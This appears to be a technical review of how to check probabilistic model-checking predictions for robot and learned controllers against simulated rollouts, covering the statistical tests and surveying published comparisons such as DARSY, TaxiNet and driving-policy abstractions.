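Time limits can expose a bad cell without any change to the starts. Suppose half the runs leave a certain cell after one step and the other half after three. Runs spend two steps there on average, so the fitted chance of leaving at each step is 0.5. In the chain, the chance of leaving within two steps is therefore 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, but only half the runs leave that soon.

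| Time limit | Chain | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 steps | 0.875 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The chain is too optimistic at two steps and too pessimistic at three. The average duration is two steps in both columns, so comparing averages would not reveal the error, and neither would comparing the probabilities of eventual departure. It is sensible to choose several step limits in advance, because the chain is exactly right at one step and a check there alone would miss the error.

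The model checker and the simulator also have to use the same time limit. If the model checker computes the probability of ever succeeding but the simulator stops every run after 1,000 steps, successes that take longer count only in the model checker's result. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) adds the error from cutting runs off to the sampling error. If each is at most 0.01, the estimate can be off by up to 0.02. The simplest solution is to put the simulator's limit into the model checker's query. Otherwise, the engineer can report a range. For example, if 530 of 1,000 runs succeed and 12 are unfinished, the success rate without a limit would have been between 0.530 and 0.542.

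### How many rollouts the comparison needs

A rollout ends in success or failure, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution if the rollouts are independent. For 530 successes in 1,000 rollouts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.53 ± 0.031. Quadrupling the number of rollouts roughly halves the margin.

The number of rollouts needed depends heavily on the formula. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 rollouts. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701, and fewer if the probability is close to 0 or 1. They recommend it for that reason, and warn against the textbook formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. Their 2024 survey of statistical model checkers found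 that only five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default.

If none of n rollouts fails, the "rule of three" puts the failure probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a robot with a failure probability of 3/n would complete n rollouts without failing only about 5% of the time. A thousand rollouts without a failure therefore support a limit of 0.003, and a limit of 0.001 takes 2,995. The rule puts the whole 5% error on one side, so its limit is lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses a guarantee of this form for neural controllers of a quadrotor and a cart with a pole. If sampling ends without a violation, the violation probability is taken to be below a chosen limit with a chosen confidence.

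Enough rollouts without a failure can refute a prediction of frequent failure. If the model gives a failure probability of 0.01 per rollout, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 rollouts is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If it gives 0.002, the chance is about 0.135, so the same result would not refute the prediction. One genuine failure is enough to refute a predicted probability of zero. Markov chains estimated by counting transitions often give zero probability to events that did not occur in the first batch of rollouts.

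All these figures assume that each rollout draws its own start. An engineer might instead pick ten starts at random and run 100 rollouts from each, which also makes 1,000. In the two-door example, the result would then depend mostly on how many of the ten starts were aligned. The real margin would be around 0.18, nearly six times the 0.031 from the binomial formula. Reusing random seeds causes a similar problem because it can produce copies of the same rollout.

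### The model's own sampling error

The bootstrap is one way to measure how much a counted chain's prediction varies by chance. The engineer draws 200 rollouts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, fits a new chain to them and runs the model checker on it. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the predictions gives an approximate interval for the original prediction.

The engineer should bootstrap by resampling whole rollouts instead of single transitions. A robot that passes door 1 is more likely to be aligned and so to pass door 2, and resampling transitions separately would lose that correlation. The bootstrap cannot create a transition that no rollout contains, so it cannot reveal failures that the rollouts missed.

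Ignoring this error can lead to a false refutation. In the test that starts at door 2, 700 of 1,000 new rollouts pass, which gives an interval from about 0.67 to 0.73 and excludes the predicted 0.757. But the prediction rests on only 140 passages through door 2. When both sources of error are included, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.057 runs from about −0.02 to 0.13, so the difference could still be due to chance. More test rollouts would barely narrow this interval. If the engineer had fitted the chain to 2,000 rollouts with the same proportions, it would run from about 0.02 to 0.09 and exclude zero.

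The intervals on individual transitions from the previous section are a more cautious alternative, but *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that precise transition probabilities do not always give a precise answer. Suppose a robot in some cell succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays there. Its chance of eventual success is 0.5. If the model instead uses 0.015 for success and 0.005 for failure, each is off by only 0.005, but the predicted chance of eventual success is 0.75. The final probabilities therefore need to be compared even when the transition probabilities are close.

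### Several properties and early stopping

An engineer who checks 20 properties of a correct model at 95% confidence should expect one false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes two corrections. The Šidák correction applies if each estimate comes from separate runs, and allows each of the 20 checks an error of 0.256%. The Bonferroni correction is the equal division already used for interval chains. It allows 0.25% per check and remains valid if the same runs serve several properties. Rollouts take a lot of compute, so engineers usually reuse them and need Bonferroni. With 1,000 rollouts and an estimated probability near 0.53, the Bonferroni correction widens the margin moderately, from 0.031 to about 0.048.

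Stopping as soon as the answer is clear also saves rollouts, but ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when used this way. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with a single unknown probability in which a suitably chosen stopping rule always ends with an interval that misses the true value. Many tools contain a milder form of this error. Only two of the ten tools that Budde and colleagues examined used a sound method by default when the user specifies a precision instead of a number of runs.

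The sequential probability ratio test avoids the problem by fixing two hypotheses and a stopping rule in advance. Suppose the model gives a failure probability of 0.01 and the engineer wants to detect a true value of 0.03 or more. A score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each success by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The engineer rejects the prediction if the score reaches 20 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/20. The probability of rejecting a correct prediction is then at most 5%, and so is the probability of accepting the prediction when the true value is 0.03 or more. Three failures in the first 17 rollouts are enough to reject, and 147 rollouts without a failure are enough to accept. For true values between 0.01 and 0.03, the test may accept or reject the prediction, so the engineer has to choose the two values carefully.

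Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid while sampling continues, and they do not require the engineer to choose two values. The method in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* needed 50 times fewer samples on average than earlier tools. That figure comes from estimating the transitions of an unknown MDP, so the saving for a single success rate may be quite different.

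### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

The model predicts a 0.757 probability of passing door 2, but the true value is 0.70. If 140 of 200 new rollouts pass, the 95% interval runs from 0.631 to 0.763. This includes the prediction, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. With 14 passes in 20 rollouts, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.88, which is wide enough to include very different predictions. The absence of a significant difference therefore shouldn't count as success, because a wrong model would be more likely to pass the test with fewer rollouts.

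An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the prediction is off by at least some margin, and the engineer needs enough data to reject that assumption. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the usual version, a pair of one-sided tests. One checks whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other checks whether it is below the upper margin. If each test allows a 5% error, passing both is the same as having the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference inside the margins.

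Suppose a policy-induced chain gives exactly 0.53, with no sampling error of its own, and the engineer has chosen a margin of 0.05 either way:

| Rollouts | Successes | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference at 5%? | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 109 | −0.043 to 0.073 | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 545 | −0.011 to 0.041 | No | Agreement |
| 20,000 | 10,800 | 0.004 to 0.016 | Yes | Agreement |
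| 1,000 | 430 | −0.126 to −0.074 | Yes | Disagreement |

The first two rows have the same success rate, 0.545, but only the second has enough rollouts to show agreement. The model in the third row is almost certainly slightly wrong, as every abstraction is, but the error is too small to matter to the engineer. An ordinary significance test would reject this model and accept the one in the first row.

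The margin should depend on how the model will be used, and the engineer has to fix it before seeing the results. If a robot needs a success rate of at least 0.50 to go into service and the model gives 0.53, a margin of 0.05 is too wide, because a robot at 0.49 could pass. Using the data to help set the margin can also make the test unreliable. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) simulated a test whose margin was a multiple of the observed spread, and found that with large samples the test wrongly declared equivalence more often than its stated error rate.

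Rare failures need a separate margin. If the model predicts a failure probability of 0.002, a robot that fails 20 times as often would still be within a margin of 0.05. A relative margin avoids this but can require a very large number of rollouts. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), which compares factory models built by AI agents with reference models, allows a relative difference of 5% for throughput and 15% for waiting times. Applying 5% to a probability of 0.002 would give a margin of 0.0001 and require about 2.6 million rollouts. A margin of a factor of two may be more realistic.

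The number of rollouts also determines how often a correct model passes. The factory study calibrated its criterion so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time. For a prediction near 0.53 and a margin of 0.05, reaching that rate takes about 1,300 rollouts. With 200, the 90% interval is wider than the space between the margins, so no result near 0.53 could pass. If the prediction comes from a counted chain, the interval should also account for the prediction's sampling error, and the engineer would need roughly 2,600 rollouts to fit the chain and another 2,600 to test it.

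*Replication of "null results"* (2023), which applies such tests to repeated scientific experiments, recommends checking how the conclusion changes with the margin. Publishing the 90% interval next to the margin lets readers do this themselves. In the second row of the table, the model would still pass with a margin of 0.042 but not with 0.04.

### Testing a bound

When a model gives a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, only a rate above that limit contradicts the model, so the right test is one-sided, not an equivalence test.

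Budde and colleagues describe how to use a confidence interval to test a predicted upper limit on the probability of failure. The rollouts support the limit if the whole interval lies below it and refute the limit if the whole interval lies above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is unknown. For example, Bacci and Parker's limit for a pendulum over six steps is 0.057. Suppose 1,000 rollouts from one start contain 62 failures. The observed rate of 0.062 is above the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.050, so the result is unknown. With 80 failures, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.066, which is above the limit, so the proof, the program or the match between model and simulator would have to be wrong.

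Before drawing that conclusion, the engineer should check that the simulator uses the same number of steps, fault probabilities and definition of failure as the model. The limit applies to every starting state in a region, and the average failure rate over the region can stay below it even when the rate from some states exceeds it. A good test therefore searches for the worst starting state. Because the worst result among many will look bad partly by chance, the engineer should then run a fresh batch of simulations from that state and judge the model only on that batch.

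A frequency below the upper limit doesn't show that the limit is tight, because even a useless limit of 1 would pass every test. But rollouts can measure how loose a limit is. If a model gives an upper limit of 0.63 and 1,000 rollouts from some start contain no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure probability from that start is below 0.003 and the limit is at least 0.627 too high.

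The same reasoning applies when the model predicts a range of probabilities. Suppose an MDP leaves a pedestrian's behaviour open and the checker bounds the success probability between 0.2 and 0.9. If simulating one pedestrian behaviour gives 0.6, the result is compatible with the model but barely tests it. The engineer learns more by simulating the behaviours most likely to push the result outside the range.

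An interval chain's predicted range holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95% for the two-door range of 0.41 to 0.64. With 80% aligned starts, 140 successes in 200 rollouts would give a simulation interval starting at 0.631, which overlaps the predicted range slightly, so this would not be enough to reject the model. With 698 successes in 1,000 rollouts, the interval would start at about 0.67, above the predicted range. For an overall error of 5%, the engineer should compute both the range and the interval at 97.5% confidence.

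## What have published comparisons found?

The most systematic published comparisons test controllers computed from the abstraction itself, not learned policies. In those studies, the model gives a guaranteed bound, and the simulated success rates have satisfied it, although some bounds were so loose that almost any result would have. For learned policies, a 2024 study of automated driving found that predictions were close to the observed values, but it is unclear which simulations produced those values. Earlier work on learned policies used model checking mainly to find and repair risky behaviour.

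### From the iCub to the TurtleBot

*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) is an early example. In it, the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, learns to reach for objects near obstacles. The robot learns in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, and the resulting policy chooses actions at random with learned probabilities. Model-checking tools then search for behaviour likely to end in a collision, and an automatic procedure corrects the policy. The abstract calls this repair "highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviors", but gives neither a predicted probability nor a frequency from simulation.

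Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015), in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, applied the same cycle to a robot that works near people. The robot leaves the factory with a learned policy, which its user then tunes at home. They aimed to verify that the probability of hitting a person was negligible and, where the user's tuning had made it too high, to repair the policy with small local changes. This abstract gives no figures either.

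A repaired policy needs new simulations even more than an unrepaired one. Repair changes the policy until the model's collision probability is low enough, so if the model underestimates the risk of some action, repair tends to steer the policy towards that action. The repaired policy also puts the robot in a different mix of situations, so any transition counts collected under the old policy may no longer describe the new one.

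In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) built a Markov chain for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. Its policy is a neural network that turns distance readings into a forward speed and a turning speed. The abstraction records only how close the robot is to the nearest obstacle. It has five states: negligible risk (for example, more than three metres away), three levels of increasing risk, and a crash. Dong and colleagues counted the transitions between these states in 300 sampled runs. A second chain, with two states, determines when the mission ends. If missions average 100 steps, this chain ends the mission with probability 1/100 at each step.

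PRISM then computes the probability that the mission ends without a crash, which fell as sensor noise increased. The paper describes this trend as "roughly aligned" with the fall in the mission success rate, but does not show the two sets of numbers together or measure the gap between them.

The success rate is also the wrong frequency to compare with the predicted safety probability, because a robot can avoid crashing without ever reaching its goal. Early in training, the policy was so cautious that the safety probability was high and the success rate low. The right frequency is the share of runs that ended without a crash.

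With that frequency, the comparison could have exposed an error even on the 300 runs used to build the chain. A chain built from counts is guaranteed to match its own runs only if the modeller also counts the endings, and this one uses a fixed chance of ending at each step instead. Suppose a mission takes exactly 100 steps unless the robot crashes, which happens with probability 0.005 at each step. The true chance of finishing safely is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. If the mission instead ends with probability 1/100 at each step, the chance is about 0.67, because short missions raise it more than long ones lower it.

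Dong and colleagues checked whether 300 runs were enough by trying up to 500, and found that the results had settled by about 300. This addresses sampling error, but the results would also settle if the chain's cells were too coarse.

### Driving policies with numbers on both sides

Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) report predictions and observed values side by side in *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied three simulated driving tasks: keeping in lane, following another car at a safe distance, and crossing an intersection. They trained a neural network for each task and ran it 1,000 times.

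To build the abstraction, they reduced each recorded situation to a few quantities, such as relative speed and distance, and divided these into narrow intervals. A clustering algorithm then merged intervals with similar rewards and similar probabilities for what happens next. At the intersection, this reduced 20,110 recorded situations to between 2,100 and 3,492 cells, depending on the rule for choosing the number of clusters. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions. The model is an MDP because it leaves the car's choice of action open.

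For comparison, Nie and colleagues also built models with two older ways of measuring how similar situations are. PRISM computed the following probabilities for the intersection, with a limit of 60 steps:

| Similarity measure | Crash | Arrival at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 18.73% | 0.17% |
| Older multi-step measure | 17.33% | 3.25% |
| New measure | 19.35% | 4.50% |
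| "Real value" | 20.80% | 4.60% |

All three models predict the crash probability to within 3.5 percentage points, but their accuracy differs more clearly on arrival. The model based on straight-line distance predicts almost no chance of arrival, which occurs in about one run in 22. When the car followed another one, however, the new measure was less accurate than the other two. It led to a predicted crash probability of 0.19%, while the others gave 0.06% and the real value was 0.00%.

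Nie and colleagues do not explain where the real values came from, which affects how strongly the agreement supports the model. They used 800 of the 1,000 runs to build each model and kept 200 for validation. The real values cannot be simple frequencies from the validation runs, because 20.80% of 200 runs would be 41.6 crashes. They would fit all 1,000 runs, as 208 crashes and 46 arrivals. If they did come from all 1,000, most of those runs were also used to build the model, which makes a close match less surprising. The paper also describes adjusting the cells repeatedly to bring the model closer to the observed data.

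If the real values came from 1,000 fresh runs, the crash prediction would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, but not three. The observed rate is 1.45 points above the prediction, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 3.6 points. Including the model's own sampling error would widen this interval.

The query and the measured frequency are also different quantities. PRISM computed the maximum probability over all choices of action, while the frequency comes from one policy. If the model is right, no policy can exceed that maximum, yet the measured frequencies of crashes and arrivals are both slightly above their predicted maximums. With 1,000 runs, chance could easily explain this. A close match is still hard to interpret, because a correct model that left the car real choices could have a maximum far above the policy's own rate.

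Gross and Spieker's method for finite environments, from the same year, merges no states and so leaves no such gap to measure.

### A learned camera system with a simple controller

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a simple controller steers. Only the perception is learned, so this is not a fully learned policy.

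The network has 24 layers, and the camera can produce countless images from the same position. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network mistakes one position or heading for another. They filled it in from 11,108 test images with known answers. In one of the three bands of heading error, for example, the network was right on 1,017 of 1,972 images, so the model assigns a probability of 0.516 to a correct reading in that band. PRISM combines these probabilities with a discrete model of the plane and the controller to compute the chance that the plane strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

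This model is based on single images rather than complete runs, so its predictions are not guaranteed to match the results of simulated taxiing. Comparing the two could also reveal an error in the model that the images cannot, because the model draws a perception error independently at each step, even though light and weather hardly change from one image to the next.

The effect could be large for the safety check that the study adds. About 82.1% of images pass the check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of three, the chance of stopping under the model is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. If the failures come from a low sun that stays in the picture, the chance is closer to 17.9%. The analysis also assumes that the mix of images stays the same in operation, and Peper and colleagues later questioned this kind of assumption.

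### A drone with a fixed controller

Researchers have been making this comparison for longer with controllers that are not learned. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues describe a drone that searches a seven-by-four grid and carries the objects it finds to a deposit site. Its fixed controller flies it along the rows in order and returns it to base when the battery runs low. In earlier work, the group had compared verification in PRISM with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many random missions and counts the outcomes.

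People wrote the model by hand, as in Webster and colleagues' study of a handover robot. The duration of each action came from small-scale simulations of a real quadrotor, and PRISM combined these durations into whole missions. PRISM's results can therefore disagree with simulations of complete missions, for example if the modeller measured every action correctly but overlooked that a low battery makes the drone slower.

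Model checking and simulation also have to cover the same missions. Two objects can be placed on the grid in 378 ways. Giaquinta and colleagues checked a separate model of about 200,000 states for each placement, to keep the models small, and averaged the results. A simulation also has to draw the placements with equal probability, or it will estimate a different average.

The group then used similar models to compute better controllers. In one layout, using PRISM to choose when to recharge raised the probability of mission success from 0.949 to 0.975 and more than halved the expected mission time. Both probabilities are PRISM predictions, which a simulation could test.

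### Controllers computed from the abstraction

A controller computed from an abstraction usually takes the same action everywhere in a cell. This makes it easier to model than a learned policy, which may switch actions within a cell. Good results for such controllers therefore do not necessarily hold for learned policies.

Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) present DARSY, a program that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, in a paper of the same name. For each cell and action, DARSY runs the simulator from the centre of the cell and records where the system goes. Around each result it draws a box large enough to contain the successors of every other point in the cell under the same random disturbance. As in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, the lower end of a transition's probability interval comes from the boxes inside the target cell, and the upper end comes from the boxes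 that touch it.

A transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible, so DARSY uses a small first batch of samples to select the cells the system is likely to reach, and a second batch to compute the intervals. Anything that lands outside the selected cells counts as a failure. DARSY then computes a controller and a lower bound on its success probability. In the experiments, each bound holds with 99.9% confidence.

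Badings and colleagues tested the bounds on 13 benchmarks by running each controller 1,000 times. These were complete runs that had played no part in building the model, although they used the same simulator. None of the bounds exceeded the observed frequency, but many were far below it. In this selection, the observed frequency stands in brackets after the bound, and the sample sizes are per cell and action:

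| Benchmark | Abstraction | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | Interval MDP | 0.055 (1.000) | 0.770 (1.000) | 0.974 (1.000) |
| Pendulum | Interval MDP | 0.000 (0.108) | 0.000 (0.967) | 0.622 (1.000) |
| Pendulum | Two-layer | 0.000 (0.997) | 0.146 (1.000) | 0.743 (1.000) |
| Temperature control | Interval MDP | 0.021 (0.993) | 0.302 (0.993) | 0.548 (0.993) |
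| Temperature control | Two-layer | 0.246 (0.993) | 0.696 (0.993) | 0.800 (0.993) |

The two-layer abstraction adds intervals for groups of neighbouring cells. A box that straddles two cells may still lie entirely inside their group.

With 1,000 samples, both pendulum controllers have a lower bound of zero on their success probability, which no simulation result could contradict. One controller succeeds in 10.8% of runs and the other in 99.7%. Very tight bounds are also hard to test. On another benchmark, DARSY gives a bound of 0.999 and all 1,000 runs succeed, but a controller that violated the bound, with a true success probability of 0.998, could plausibly do the same. The test is most informative for bounds between these extremes. For example, 1,000 successes in a row are strong evidence for a bound of 0.974.

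The hill-climbing car also shows how much simulation a tight bound can require. The task takes many steps, and the checker can use the worst case at each one. If that lowers the bound by only 0.1% per step, the bound falls by almost 10% over 100 steps. The model has about 250,000 cells and three actions, so taking 100,000 samples for each cell-action pair requires roughly 75 billion simulated transitions. The 1,000 successful test runs alone support a lower limit of 0.993 at the same 99.9% confidence, but only for one controller and one start. The abstraction supplies the controller and a bound for every start.

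*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, the 2025 paper behind DARSY's basic method, makes no numerical comparison between model checking and simulation. Its example is a car that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The interval MDP has 144 cells and comes from 200 million noisy observations. The bounds were useless until the method divided each cell into smaller pieces to calculate the probabilities. The paper plots 100 simulated runs of the resulting controller but reports no success rate. As printed, the task places all but a single corner of the goal outside the permitted area, so anyone who repeats the experiment will have to correct it.

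### Why the bounds are loose

An interval MDP can give loose bounds even when all its intervals are correct. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) give a small example in *Beyond Interval MDPs*. The random disturbance falls into one of five regions, each with probability 1/5, and one region always takes the system to cell 5 or cell 6. The system therefore reaches one of those two cells with probability at least 1/5. But an interval MDP has a separate interval for each cell, and each of these two intervals has a lower bound of zero because the system might land in the other cell. In the worst case, the checker sets both probabilities to zero at once, which is impossible in the real system.

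Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative, a set-valued MDP, assigns the probability of 1/5 to the pair of cells, and the checker uses the worse of the two. They prove that this never gives a wider range than an interval MDP with the same cells and disturbance regions. Their method requires the system's equations and the distribution of the disturbance, so the model does not depend on sampled runs.

To test the ranges, they picked 100 cells at random and simulated 1,000 runs from a start in each. The table gives the average predicted range, followed by the average observed frequency in brackets:

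| Task | Cells | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, two variables | 901 | 0.645–1.000 (0.996) | 0.923–1.000 (0.999) |
| Wheeled robot, three variables | 27,001 | 0.048–0.976 (0.866) | 0.411–0.969 (0.913) |
| Temperature in four rooms | 20,737 | 0.857–1.000 (1.000) | 0.975–1.000 (1.000) |

The widest range, from 0.048 to 0.976, excludes very little. Dividing the disturbance into 101 regions instead of 37 raised the lower end of that range to 0.479, and raised the lower end of the set-valued model's range from 0.411 to 0.707. The robots' observed frequencies differ between the two models because each model produces its own controller.

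The paper concludes from these results that all the approaches are correct, but averages can fall within the predicted range even when the results for individual starts do not. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 to 0.4 for one start and 0.6 to 0.8 for another, and the simulator gives 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Both predictions are wrong, yet the average frequency, 0.5, is in the middle of the average range, 0.4 to 0.6. The 1,000 runs per start would be enough to check each start separately, with a correction for making 100 tests.

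The temperature task is the closest of the three to validating a learned policy, because its controller is a fixed look-up table rather than one derived from the abstraction. The model checker only verifies that the temperatures stay within limits for 15 steps.

### Closeness and violation

The comparisons with numbers on both sides look like this when put together:

| Study and task | Controller | Prediction | Observed | Simulated runs | Runs independent of the model? |
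|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, intersection crashes | Learned | 19.35% | 20.80% | 1,000, of which 800 built the model | Unclear |
| Badings and colleagues, hill-climbing car | Computed from the abstraction | At least 0.974 | 1.000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Gracia and Lahijanian, robot with three variables | Computed from the abstraction | 0.048–0.976 | 0.866 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Gracia and Lahijanian, four rooms | Fixed look-up table | 0.857–1.000 | 1.000 | 100,000 | Yes |

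The driving study checks whether the prediction is close to the observed value, while the other studies check only whether the observed value breaks a bound. None of them does both for a learned policy. MOSAIC gives guaranteed bounds for learned policies, but Bacci and Parker did not compare those bounds with rollouts. The four-room experiment could be a template for such a study. A trained network would replace the look-up table, and the analysis would have to establish which actions the network picks within each cell, as MOSAIC's does.

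## Does a matching probability mean that the model is right?

Suppose a modeller gives the two-door robot a 0.60 chance of passing door 1 and a 0.883 chance of passing door 2. The model checker multiplies them and returns 0.53, the same result as for the fitted chain, whose probabilities are 0.70 and 0.757. Both of the modeller's probabilities are wrong by at least 0.10, but one is too low and the other too high, so the errors cancel. A modeller could easily get such numbers by setting them by hand or measuring each door in a separate experiment, but not by counting transitions in complete rollouts.

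The error matters when someone uses the model for another purpose. Of the 200 rollouts, 60 fail at door 1 and 34 at door 2. The wrong chain predicts 80 and 14, so an engineer who relied on it would spend nearly all the repair effort on door 1.

Larger errors can cancel when a model contains loops. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) models a fruit-picking robot as a Markov chain. The robot gets into position with probability 0.9 and then tries to pick a fruit. The pick fails with probability x, after which the robot either starts again, with probability y, or gives up. Its chance of success is 0.9(1 − x)/(1 − 0.9xy). A robot that fails 11% of its picks and never retries succeeds with probability 0.80, and so does one that fails 56% of its picks and always retries. If positioning, picking and deciding each use one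 unit of energy, the first robot uses 2.0 units on average and the second uses 4.8. Comparing energy use as well as success would therefore distinguish the two robots.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that adding a test never enlarges the set of models that pass. With enough independent tests, either only the true model remains or, if no model of the chosen type can describe the system, none does. Their tests check one-step predictions from every state, so they cover transitions and not just final outcomes.

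### Testing the transitions

Comparing the individual transition probabilities, as well as the final probability, with new rollouts can reveal errors that cancel out. If 200 new rollouts give the same counts as the original ones, the transition intervals are the same as in the interval chain, 0.622 to 0.771 and 0.666 to 0.834. They exclude both 0.60 and 0.883.

Small errors in the transitions can still add up, as in the earlier example where errors of 0.005 changed the result from 0.5 to 0.75. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, give two limits on the total error. Suppose that two chains have the same states, and that from each state the probability of moving into any given set of states differs by at most ε between them. Then:

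- The probability of any event that depends only on the first k steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.
- The probability of ever reaching the goal differs by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches the goal or can no longer do so.

With ε = 0.01, the first limit is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. The second limit can equal the actual change, as it does in the earlier example. A run there lasts 50 steps on average, so the limit is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, which is the change that occurred.

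If runs average 100 steps, an engineer would need to estimate every transition probability to within 0.0005 for the second limit to guarantee a final error below 0.05. That could take 3.8 million visits to a single cell.

Passing both tests doesn't show that the cells are good, because the fitted chain would also pass a transition test on new rollouts with the original mix of aligned and misaligned robots.

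### A model with random perception

Peper and colleagues build transition tests into a method for robots that steer by camera. At each step, the robot takes an image, uses it to estimate its position, chooses an action based on that estimate and moves. Lighting and other conditions make the estimate random, but the controller and equations of motion are known and deterministic.

Each abstract state combines a cell of true positions with a bin of estimates. The method builds the model and tests it in four stages:

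1. For each cell of true positions, it counts how often the estimates fall into each bin and puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency.
2. For each combination of cell and bin, it applies the controller and the equations of motion at the corners, draws a box around the results and allows a move to every cell that the box touches. These moves are open choices, because the model does not record where in the cell the robot is.
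3. PRISM computes the worst-case success probability of the resulting interval MDP.
4. New runs, possibly from different surroundings, show whether the intervals still fit.

The last stage uses a Dirichlet distribution for each cell, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Here it describes which estimate probabilities are plausible given the new data. The program starts with one imaginary observation in each bin and adds the real counts. It then draws many lists at random from the distribution. The cell's conformance is the share of these lists in which every probability lies inside the model's interval. The whole model's conformance is the median over all cells.

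If PRISM gives a lower bound of 0.69 and the conformance is 0.95, the intended guarantee is that an engineer can be 95% confident that the robot's probability of success in the new surroundings is at least 0.69.

### One cell in numbers

Suppose the estimates in a cell are either right or wrong, and 140 of 200 training estimates are right. With an allowed error of 5%, divided between the two bins, the model's interval for a right estimate is again 0.622 to 0.771. The conformance then depends on the new data as follows:

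| New estimates | Right | Average after adding the imaginary observations | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 0.698 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.682 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.599 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.600 | 0.02 |

The first two rows have the same frequency, 70%, but 20 estimates are too few to show that the true probability lies inside the interval. Low conformance can therefore mean that the surroundings have changed or that the cell has too little data.

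The imaginary observations have more influence when there are many bins. In one example from the study, a cell has 28 real observations spread over 11 bins, so the 11 imaginary observations make up 28% of the total.

### The goal-reaching experiment

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a synthetic task with a hand-written controller, not a learned policy. A simulated robot starts at (0, 0) and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The robot has access to its own position but gets only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position, with random noise that shrinks as it approaches. The controller moves the robot toward the estimated waypoint in steps of at most 0.7 units.

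The model divides the area into 576 cells, each half a unit wide, with 200 estimates per cell. It has about 16,000 transitions and took two minutes to build on a laptop. PRISM's lower bound on the probability of success was 0.6909 from (0, 0) and 0.8430 from (7.5, 7.5), which was the closest of the ten reported starting points to the waypoint.

To test the model, the group simulated 1,000 runs in each of 14 batches. Four batches used the original noise. In the other ten, the noise also had a constant offset, which shifted every estimate. The results include these:

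| Shift in the estimates | Success rate | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four batches) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 |

Conformance was zero in all ten shifted batches, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would separate them from all the unshifted ones. The smallest of these shifts, 2.45 units, is almost five bins wide and halves the success rate, so a much cruder test would probably have detected it too.

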